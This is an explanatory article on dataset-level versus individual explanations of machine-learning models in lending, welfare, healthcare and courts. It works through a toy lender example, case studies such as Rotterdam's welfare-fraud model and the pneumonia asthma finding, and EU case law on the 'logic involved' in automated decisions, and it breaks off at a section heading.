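# Dataset-level explanations of machine-learning models in high-stakes decisions

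## Models that decide about people, and two kinds of explanation

A dataset-level explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves over a whole set of cases, such as every loan application a bank received last year. An individual explanation describes why the model gave its output in one of those cases. Both exist because banks, hospitals, welfare offices and courts use such models to help decide who gets credit, treatment, benefits or release from prison. The people who receive a model's output usually can't see how the model produced it from a person's record, and often their supervisors and judges can't either.

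### From a score to a decision

A predictive model is a rule that takes in facts about a person and returns an estimate of something not yet known, such as whether they will repay a loan or be back in hospital within a month. Each fact is called an input, or usually a "feature" in the research literature. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and a training algorithm adjusts the rule until its estimates fit those outcomes, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The resulting rule is called the fitted model.

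The estimate is usually a risk score, and someone has to choose a threshold to turn it into a decision. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) describes a lender that uses its model to assess the risk of default and turns that assessment into "approve" or "deny". In public services, the threshold often depends on staffing. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) mention a mental-health outreach programme that could take on only 200 people at a time, and a housing team that could inspect around 300 buildings a month. Agencies like these rank everyone by score and work down from the top, so a person's place depends on other people's scores as well as their own. Most such systems aren't fully automatic. A social worker or health worker sees the score and accepts or overrides it, and Amarasinghe and colleagues treat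 the model and the worker as one decision-maker.

A decision is high-stakes because of its effect on the person. In its 2025 memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) classified AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on, among other things, someone's civil rights, health, or access to credit, housing or a job. OMB presumes AI to be high-impact in uses that include medical diagnosis and decisions about federal loans, continued eligibility for benefits, bail and parole.

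The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. The federal personnel office (OPM) says in *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process* that an output generally falls outside the phrase if an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the logic before adopting the result. The same score could therefore count as high-impact in one office but not in another. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* looks broader, because it covers any automated technology that a business uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

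### One lender, 1,000 applicants

A made-up lender makes the rest easier to follow. It has 1,000 applicants and knows three yes/no facts about each. Half of them, 500 people, have missed a payment in the past (M). Half have a low income (L). Only 2%, or 20 people, have lived for less than a year at their present address (A). The three facts are independent, meaning that none of them gives any hint about the others: 10 of the 20 recent movers have missed a payment, the same share as among everyone else. The lender's model computes

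risk score = 0.10 + 0.20M + 0.10L + 0.50A

where each letter stands for 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The lender refuses anyone who scores 0.50 or more.

One applicant, Dana, has missed a payment, does not have a low income, and moved eight months ago. Her score is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.50 = 0.80, and the lender turns her down. An individual explanation could list the parts of her score: everyone starts at 0.10, the missed payment added 0.20, the recent move added 0.50, and income added nothing. Or it could show how changing one fact would have affected the decision. With a clean payment record, Dana would have scored 0.60 and the lender would still have refused her. With a year or more at her address, she would have scored 0.30 and got the loan. Both explanations are correct, but the first gives two reasons for her score, while the second identifies the only one whose removal would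 have reversed the refusal.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what an input contributed in one case from the weight the model gives it. Low income contributed zero to Dana's score because her income isn't low. The model still adds 0.10 for each of the 500 applicants with low incomes, and nobody could learn that from Dana's explanation alone.

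An attribution score measures how much one input moved the output in one case. The best-known way to compute these scores is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing credit among players. SHAP measures contributions from the average output over a dataset rather than from zero, so its scores for Dana would differ a little from the figures above.

A dataset-level explanation describes the model's behavior across all 1,000 applicants. It might rank the three inputs by how much they matter to the model, plot the average score as one input changes, or give an even simpler rule whose results mostly match the model's.

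### Black boxes and explanations from outside

The lender's formula is an interpretable model, which means its form is simple enough that people can work out what it will do from the model itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that an all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, because a form that suits a credit analyst may not suit a radiologist. Li notes that two kinds of interpretable model, logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs, converted into a probability) and decision trees (a branching series of questions), remain common in credit scoring.

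The opposite is a black-box model. According to Rudin, a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as large neural networks tend to be, or because its owner keeps it secret. If the lender won't disclose its three-term formula, the formula is a black box to Dana and her lawyer, even though it is short. COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts and parole authorities use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, is a black box because it is secret.

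When a model is a black box, people resort to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method, applied after training, describes the model's behaviour. Some of these methods only need to run the model on cases and record its outputs. Rudin objects that the description can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, it would be the model and nobody would need the black box. She prefers interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and suggests calling the outputs of many post-hoc methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since "explanation" overstates what they provide.

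Her wording suits dataset-level explanations well. A summary has to leave things out, which does no harm if the omissions don't bear on the question somebody is asking. Whether they do is hard to tell with a real black box but easy with the toy lender, because we can compare the summary with the whole formula.

### What "global" covers

Researchers usually call individual explanations "local" and the other kind "global". The second word does double duty, and two statements about the lender bring out the difference:

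- Whatever else is true of an applicant, a recent move adds 0.50 to the score.
- Among these 1,000 applicants, a recent move raised the score of 20 people.

The upper statement is about every possible input. It holds for all eight combinations of the three yes/no facts, even if no recent mover ever applies. The lower statement is about a dataset, so its number would change with different applicants.

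Published definitions differ on whether a global explanation must cover the whole input space or can be based on a set of inputs. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reserves "global" for explanations that hold for all valid inputs, and Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, likewise aim to explain the model's behaviour across the entire input space. *Trustworthy AI* (2021), by contrast, describes global methods as summarising the model from a batch of inputs. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) defines a global explanation as E(f, D), which depends on both the model f and the dataset D. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) takes a middle position, calling an explanation global relative to a chosen region, such as the inputs on which the model is meant to be used.

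For the toy lender the distinction hardly matters, since its 1,000 applicants include all eight combinations of inputs. With 30 yes/no inputs, there would be more than a billion combinations, and 1,000 applicants could cover less than one in a million of them. Koriche and Bounia warn that an explanation fitted to so small a sample can miss interactions between inputs that appear only in other combinations. But many of those combinations describe no possible applicant, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The dataset of a lender's past decisions is the right thing to describe when judging those decisions, but it is a much weaker guide to what will happen to a new applicant who resembles none of the earlier ones.

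### The model, the data, the population and the causes

Even when it is clear how many cases "Recent moves matter" covers, the statement could be about any of four things.

| Subject of the claim | The claim, for the address input | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted model | A recent move adds 0.50 to the score | The formula, or tests run on the model |
| The data | Recent movers in the lender's past records defaulted more often | Those records |
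| The population | Recent movers default more often among everyone who might apply | A sound sample and statistical inference |
| The causes in the world | Moving house makes people more likely to default | An experiment, or strong assumptions about causes |

*From Correlation to Causation* (2022) describes interpretation as working backwards from the model to the dataset and then to the population, with trustworthy explanations harder to get at each step. If the lender's training records contain as few recent movers as its applicant pool does, a handful of unlucky borrowers could account for the entire 0.50. The claim about the model would then be true even though the claim about the population was false. And if recent movers really do default more often, the reason might be that people who lose their jobs both move somewhere cheaper and fall behind on their debts. In that case, keeping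 them at their old address would not help them repay.

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) sharpen these distinctions by asking what makes an input irrelevant. For the fitted model, an input is irrelevant if changing it alone never changes the output. The matching measure, which uses no data on people, is the largest change in output the input can produce this way. It is 0.50 for the address input. For the data-generating population, there are several tests of irrelevance: the input carries no information about the outcome by itself, it carries none once the other inputs are known, or removing it does not change the best achievable prediction error. For causes, an input is irrelevant if setting it to a different value does not change the distribution of outcomes.

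An input can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a lender removed income from its model, income would still predict default among borrowers. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) formalizes this for prediction error. The loss from excluding an input, measured with the best possible predictor, is a property of the population, not of any fitted algorithm. Two lenders with the same pool of borrowers would therefore get the same value, even if their models were very different. Some analysts also ask about the training procedure, which the software package *xplainfi* (2026) treats as a separate target. Studying it usually means refitting the model many times on resampled data.

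In disputes about discrimination, people often assume that a model uses race because its scores differ by race. Rudin points out that most models for predicting re-arrest don't explicitly use race but do use age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in all the datasets she has worked with. A model's scores can therefore differ by race even if the model doesn't use race.

Even researchers often confuse these claims. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or the related method LIME. About 42.5% of them treated explanations of a model as evidence about the world behind the data, such as which phone features customers prefer. Wang and colleagues then ran both methods on simulated data, where they knew the true relationships. The explanations often looked reasonable on average but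 were sometimes badly wrong, even when the model predicted well. The main property of the data behind these errors was correlation between inputs. They conclude that such explanations can suggest hypotheses but should not be used to confirm them.

Interpreting explanations causally is even riskier. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains that ordinary models exploit associations, and that changing one input in the real world may change others too. Suppose an applicant with a low income hears that her income counts against her, and moves to another city for a better-paid job. The higher income lowers her score by 0.10, but the move raises it by 0.50.

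The fitted model is the natural thing to explain when holding a lender accountable for its decisions, because the lender built and used it. But even an accurate description of the model cannot show whether the lender had good grounds for the 0.50, because that depends on facts about borrowers.

### Who answers to whom

The term "accountability" is used loosely in politics, but the political scientist Mark Bovens proposed a narrow meaning that much of the work on algorithms has since adopted. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist, and the consequences range from fines to public embarrassment.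 Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information, though some scholars consider reporting and debate sufficient.

Transparency isn't enough under this definition. If the toy lender posts a ranking of its three inputs on its website, nobody in particular is entitled to question the ranking, and the lender faces no consequences if it is wrong. The ranking becomes part of an account if the lender presents it to a banking supervisor who can demand the underlying records and order changes.

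Identifying the two parties may take some work when a machine-learning system is involved. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that the accountable actor may be a company officer or the official who bought the system, rather than the engineer who caused the harm. Anyone harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always belongs in the forum.

Members of a forum don't all need the same information. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) apply Bovens's model to algorithmic systems and ask that an account be accurate, proportionate, relevant to the relationship, and comprehensible to the people who receive it. The lender owes an account to both Dana and the banking supervisor. Dana wants to know why it refused her, and the breakdown of her 0.80 largely explains why. The supervisor has to judge how the lender treats applicants in general, and learns very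 little from that breakdown about the other 999.

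## Deciding whether a question concerns the whole model

Before computing a summary, it helps to settle whether the question is about the model or about one person's result. A quick test is whether the answer would change for a different applicant. "How much does a recent move add to the score?" has the same answer for every applicant, so it is about the lender's model. The answer to "Why did the lender refuse this applicant?" depends on the applicant, so that question is about one person's result.

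### The argument and its missing step

The case for dataset-level explanations rests on three premises:

1. A deployed model applies one policy to many people.
2. Some faults in a policy are patterns that no single case shows.
3. People who approve, monitor or challenge a system have to judge the policy.

A model applies one policy to every case. Unlike a tired loan officer, a lender's formula can't treat two identical applicants differently, so any mistake in it recurs whenever the same facts do. But the policy lasts only as long as that version of the model, and some agencies retrain theirs every year.

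The toy lender also has a pattern that no single file reveals. Dana's breakdown makes her missed payment look like part of the reason for her refusal, but payment history never changes the lender's decision. An applicant who hasn't moved recently can score at most 0.40, and one who has scores at least 0.60. The lender therefore refuses the 20 recent movers among its 1,000 applicants and lends to everyone else, including 490 of the 500 people who have missed a payment.

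If the premises hold, a banking supervisor needs evidence that covers many cases, but that evidence doesn't have to be an explanation. The supervisor could count the model's errors group by group, which requires no account of how the model uses its inputs. The premises support a dataset-level explanation only if the fault also lies in how the model uses its inputs. This is true of some well-known failures but not all.

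### Who asks what

Drawing on more than a hundred public-policy projects, Amarasinghe and colleagues sort the people around a model into developers, senior decision-makers and regulators, frontline staff, and those affected by the decisions. The table below adds courts and validators, who check a model before an organisation uses it.

| Who asks | About the whole model | About one decision |
|---|---|---|
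| Developers | Does the model rely on information it won't have in real use? | Why did this test case come out so oddly? |
| Validators | Do the inputs move the score in directions an expert would expect? | Mostly spot checks |
| Regulators | Does the system treat some groups worse, and on what grounds? | Did the firm handle this complaint properly? |
| Courts | Does the system discriminate against a class of people? | Was this refusal lawful? |
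| Caseworkers | For what kinds of people is the score unreliable? | Should I accept this score, and what help does this person need? |
| Affected people | Do people like me get worse scores? | Is my record correct, and what would change the result? |

Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts which police officers are at risk of an incident such as unjustified use of force. A police department often takes a long time to rule on whether an incident was justified. If developers train the model on complete incident records, they may accidentally include that later ruling, which won't be available when the model makes a real prediction. The model then looks excellent in testing, but a developer who sees the case status near the top of a list of important inputs has a good chance of catching the mistake.

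Caseworkers mostly need answers about individual cases. Suppose 5% of homes contain lead hazards, and 30% of the homes that a model flags turn out to have them. Inspecting flagged homes finds hazards six times as often as inspecting at random, but the model is still wrong about 70% of the homes it flags. An inspector visiting a flagged home wants to know whether the model is wrong about that home.

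Some questions concern both an individual decision and the whole model. A man who asks whether an agency scored him higher because of his poor Dutch is asking about his own score, but if he suspects discrimination, he also has to find out how the agency scores other people whose Dutch is poor.

### Faults that lie in the model

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) The project also tried a less accurate model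 made of readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying.

The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia fitted the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that had lowered their death rate.

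The researchers never explained the neural network, but they assumed that it also treated asthma as protective, and they knew several ways to remove that pattern. They decided against using the network because it might contain similar patterns that they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, the network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had the same problem with asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

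Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible model that people can still read to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model's score is a sum of 46 curves or steps, one for each input, and ten terms for pairs of inputs. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also showed two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably because those patients got earlier or more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120, because staff had entered normal readings as zero. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a black-box method that combines many decision trees.

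An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the asthma problem or even rewarded it. The asthmatics in the test records had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them low-risk scored better. Caruana (2022) makes this point in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a set of slides, and adds that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before it is used to guide treatment. The recorded outcomes were misleading in this case, but reading the model helped.

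However, an interpretable model exposed the fault, and nobody tested whether a post-hoc summary of the neural network would have done so. An accurate average effect for asthma would probably have been enough if a doctor had looked at it. An explanation of one asthmatic patient's score might also have alarmed a doctor, but with a view of the whole model, nobody has to pick the right patient first. But when Caruana and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to hospital readmissions, with 3,956 inputs, it was too large to examine in full, and they showed the explanations for three patients instead.

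Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model was harder to interpret. It combined 500 decision trees to score people on 315 inputs. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to score about 30,000 welfare recipients and selected roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the model through records requests and long negotiation. It also got the training data, which the city had accidentally left in the source code of a web file.

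The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse and WIRED, starts with a typical 30-year-old man who ranks 16,815th on a list where people above about 27,000 risk investigation. The reporters then change him step by step. Making him a woman moves him up 4,542 places, two children add 2,134, the end of a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. These changes turn him into "Sara", an invented single mother who ranks above the cutoff.

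Sara's climb doesn't show how the model treats single mothers in general. Men and women can go down different branches of a decision tree, so being male can raise some people's scores and lower others'. To find the general effect, Lighthouse made two copies of the training data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. In the unaltered data, women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's. With only gender changed, the gap grew to almost 0.02, so other differences between men and women had offset about half of it. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth.

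The experiment gave the opposite result for parents. Their share of the top tenth was almost 1.7 times their share overall, but making everyone a parent of one child raised that group's share by a factor of only 1.09, so most of the excess came from things that go along with having children. Setting everyone's Dutch to poor made people 2.2 times as likely to be in the top tenth as setting it to good.

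These comparisons amount to a dataset-level explanation, and they revealed the fault. A ranking of inputs would have been much less useful, because it shows neither the direction of an effect nor the evidence for it. The city's own evaluations had already ranked age first, with nearly three times the impact of the next input. The evidence for age's effect was poor because the training data included only 52 people under 27, by Lighthouse's count, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

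Lighthouse couldn't find out whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the results of its past investigations. Women's higher scores might reflect real violations or where investigators had looked before. Some standards don't depend on how often each group breaks the rules. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination to select people as high-risk because of their language. Proving that requires evidence about how the model uses language, which Lighthouse had. Rotterdam, which had stopped using the model in 2021, acknowledged the findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions.

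### Faults that only outcomes reveal

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such product, which affected millions of patients. Among people with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

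The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used cost as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the software scored them as if they were healthier.

Obermeyer and colleagues found this by comparing scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. They didn't need to know how the model weighed its inputs, and a summary of those weights probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so even a perfect summary would have described a model that predicted costs well. A reader of the product's documentation could have asked whether cost was a sensible target, which is a question about the whole system, but measuring how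 much harm that choice did required health data.

That harm may vary in size. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that the finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre. But the mistake is easy to repeat elsewhere, since developers often design such tools to predict spending, according to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024).

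*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 37 experts convened by ESMO, a European society of cancer specialists. For AI-based biomarkers, the panel considered ground truth, performance and generalizability essential, and explainability only recommended. The health-cost case supports putting ground truth first, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. The asthma case is a warning against relying on performance, which looked fine when measured on the recorded deaths.

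Amsterdam gave its welfare model, Smart Check, almost every safeguard available. The city designed it to take over from the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which came from a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model closely related to the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It had only 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

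Amsterdam then ran the model on earlier applications and had staff re-investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to error counts published by Lighthouse Reports, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Among people whose applications didn't merit investigation, it flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken, at 39.6% compared with 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants. The city decided that the first measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, was the one that mattered.

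Anyone with access to the model could inspect how it used each of its 15 inputs, but nationality wasn't one of them. Finding the bias required each applicant's nationality and an investigator's verdict on the application, both of which came from outside the model.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training cases according to nationality and whether the case had merited investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. From June to August 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations but was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one. The city cancelled the project that November. Lighthouse suspects that the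 threshold was too low, which could account for the extra investigations, but found the reversal harder to explain, and being able to read the model had not helped anyone foresee it.

In March 2022, before there were any test results, the city's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, called for an end to the experiment. It argued that using an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That is also a judgement about the whole policy, and the city cannot settle it with an explanation or an error count.

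### What one explanation reveals about other cases

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that inferring a model's policy from a large number of individual explanations often fails, even when every explanation is exactly correct.

Günther and colleagues start with what the recipient already knows about the model, expressed as the set of models it could be, such as all decision trees with at most four levels. Learning the output for one case rules out some of these, and an explanation of that output may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it lets the recipient draw some new conclusion about the model's outputs on other cases. More exactly, if cases are sampled at random, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a pattern of outputs on them that was still possible when the recipient knew only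 the original output. This is a weak requirement, which they regard as necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

Several popular explanation methods are uninformative if the model could be arbitrarily complicated. SHAP explanations, for instance, are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of some depth, but they become informative once the recipient knows a limit on the depth. The proof that they are uninformative without a limit uses the fact that a person's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that match the person exactly on at least one input. When inputs vary continuously, a random sample will almost never contain such a match. A deep enough tree can therefore give any outputs on the sample while leaving the person's SHAP scores unchanged.

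Counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed case that the model would decide differently, have the same weakness unless the changed case is guaranteed to be the nearest one with a different decision. With that guarantee, every closer case must get the original decision. In practice, software searches for a reasonably close case without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

Dana's case roughly illustrates the result, although her inputs are only yes/no facts. Suppose the lender tells her that she would have scored 0.30 if she had lived at her address for a year. If she knows that the model adds a fixed amount for each fact, she can conclude that a recent move adds 0.50 to anyone's score. Without knowing anything about the model's form, she learns only the score of one other, imaginary applicant.

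The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so they support the claim that going through cases one by one won't necessarily reveal a policy. They are also a problem for dataset-level explanations, which are often made by averaging the SHAP scores of many people. An average can't rule out any possibility that the separate explanations together leave open.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because Günther and colleagues require conclusions to be certain. They leave open what a recipient could conclude with high probability, which is what sampling normally supports. Lighthouse's comparison of everyone as a man with everyone as a woman gives a good estimate of the average difference for similar people, though it guarantees nothing about the next applicant.

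They suggest publishing information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. A limit on how deep the trees are, or on how quickly the output can change, would be enough. But such a limit describes the whole model, so even the recipient of an individual explanation needs some whole-model information before safely applying it to another case. The limit also has to be useful. Each of Rotterdam's 500 trees used at most nine questions, but the combined model could still be extremely complicated.

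### Reasons for one refusal

Many people would object that focusing on policies neglects the individual. Someone who is refused a loan deserves the reasons for that refusal, and an average can't provide them. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that such a person needs enough detail to spot and dispute an error in the data or the model, and needs to know what changes they could realistically make, such as paying off debt.

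Suppose the lender recorded the wrong date for Dana's move, and she has lived at her address for eighteen months. With the right date, she would have got the loan. Even an accurate description of 1,000 applicants could not show that the date in her file is wrong.

An accurate average can also badly misdescribe Dana's case. Koriche and Bounia measure how well a few inputs account for a model's decisions by checking how often pairs of people who match on those inputs get the same decision. For the toy lender, payment history scores 96% on this measure because the lender approves nearly everyone. Dana's figure is only 2%, because she is one of just ten applicants refused among the 500 who have missed a payment.

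The objection is right about what Dana deserves, but an explanation may be only a small part of it. Innani and colleagues define "contestability" as whether people can inspect, challenge, override or appeal a model's output, and they judge it by the procedures available. In Rotterdam, investigators searched one mother's laundry and counted the toothbrushes in her home. An official review later upheld her complaint about the investigators, but the system was so opaque that people found it nearly impossible to challenge being selected for investigation.

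An individual explanation also doesn't always give a refused person the best argument. If the lender's record of Dana's move is correct, she may want to argue that eight months at an address is a poor reason to deny anyone credit. Her strongest evidence would be the pattern of the lender's decisions across all its applicants, which she can't get from her own file.

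## What the law asks for: general logic or reasons in one case

Whether Dana can learn the pattern of the lender's decisions depends partly on where she applied. In the United States, the lender must tell her why it refused her, but it doesn't have to tell her anything about its other applicants. In the European Union, it must also give her some explanation of how its scoring works, though judges and scholars have disagreed about how general that explanation can be. Banks and developers have separate duties to supervisors, which come closest to requiring a dataset-level explanation.

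| Law or guidance | Who explains to whom | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | An organisation that decides automatically, to the person affected | Both, with the emphasis on the person's own result |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to applicant | Both |
| EU AI Act, Article 11 | Developer to public authorities | The whole model |
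| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Developer to the organisation using the system | The whole model, with help in reading single outputs |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system, to the person affected | One decision, and the system's part in it |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender to refused applicant | One decision |
| US guidance on bank models (2026) | Bank to its managers and examiners | The whole model, but with no enforceable duty |
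| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Financial institution to its managers and supervisor | The whole model |

### What "logic" means in the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from making fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision and about its likely consequences.

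Lawyers have argued for years over the word "logic". In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) describes a narrow reading by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who held in 2017 that the article covers only how a system works in general, which a company could describe before anyone applied. Other scholars and the European data protection authorities replied that people have a right to contest automated decisions and can't do so without knowing the grounds for them. The text doesn't settle the matter, since the only explicit mention of explaining a decision is in the non-binding preamble.

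The toy lender could satisfy the narrow reading by sending every applicant the same page about its three inputs. The broader reading would require it to tell Dana that her recent move took her over the threshold.

The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to decide who owes the information. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the input weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the Court ruled differently, the woman could have asked only the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

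The judgment left open how much SCHUFA had to explain, but Advocate General Priit Pikamäe had addressed this in his advisory opinion to the Court. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) reads the opinion as requiring both a global explanation, the aggregate weights of the factors, and a local one, the reasons for the particular result.

The Court answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested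 that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

For Dana, that could be one sentence about her recent move. A ranking of the lender's three inputs would not meet the standard, because it leaves out what the lender did with her data. But the Court's "principles" are partly general, since the lender's rule about recent moves applies to everyone.

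The Court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A regulator may therefore see the full formula even if Dana doesn't.

### The rulings on aggregate weights

Before *Dun & Bradstreet*, some national courts seemed to ask for much less. In the best-known example, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases in April 2023 that London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' software assigned passengers, set fares and estimated the probability of fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had accused six drivers of fraud or other harmful activity and deactivated their accounts. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed these decisions, but according to the barristers'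 chambers Fountain Court, the court found the reviews little more than symbolic. The decisions therefore counted as fully automated, and the drivers had a right to an explanation.

Górski cites one of the Uber rulings (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793) as holding that a company has to disclose only aggregate weights, which describe all cases together. Metikoš concludes instead that the court arguably did require companies to explain the individual decision. The passage he quotes from the Uber judgment requires information about the factors Uber considered and their weighting at an aggregate level. The Ola ruling of the same day (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:804) requires information complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision.

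Metikoš's reading is more convincing. The quoted passage requires a company to disclose aggregate weights, but it doesn't limit disclosure to them. The phrase closely follows guidelines from the European data protection authorities, which recommend disclosing aggregate weights because the weights help people challenge decisions. Pikamäe used the same phrase in an opinion that also called for reasons, so the Amsterdam court's borrowing of it is weak evidence that the court meant to exclude reasons.

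Still, aggregate weights may not supply the reasons the Ola ruling requires. Suppose the toy lender told Dana how much each input adds to the score of an average applicant. Her address would rank last, because few applicants have moved recently. She would probably conclude that she was denied the loan because of her payment record. If "weight" meant the number in the formula, address would rank first. A court that orders a company to disclose weights "at an aggregate level" needs to specify which kind of weight it means.

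The Amsterdam court was stricter about secrecy, holding that protecting trade secrets did not justify withholding everything, since the companies could disclose part of the information. Six months later a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

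Górski says the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar position on aggregate weights (case W252 2246581-1). Whatever either court intended, national courts must now follow *Dun & Bradstreet*, and a company that discloses only aggregate weights would struggle to show that it had explained how it used a particular person's data.

The Berlin data protection authority had already taken this view in May 2023, when it fined a bank €300,000. The bank's software had rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good income. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring, so he could not tell whether the software had made a mistake in his case.

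The Amsterdam court also held that the right in Article 15(1)(h) covers only fully automated decisions, and this limit may matter more. A company would have no duty under that provision if a human reviewer had real authority over the decision. Metikoš objects that software often plays a crucial part in decisions that a person formally makes. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

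### Newer EU duties for lenders and developers

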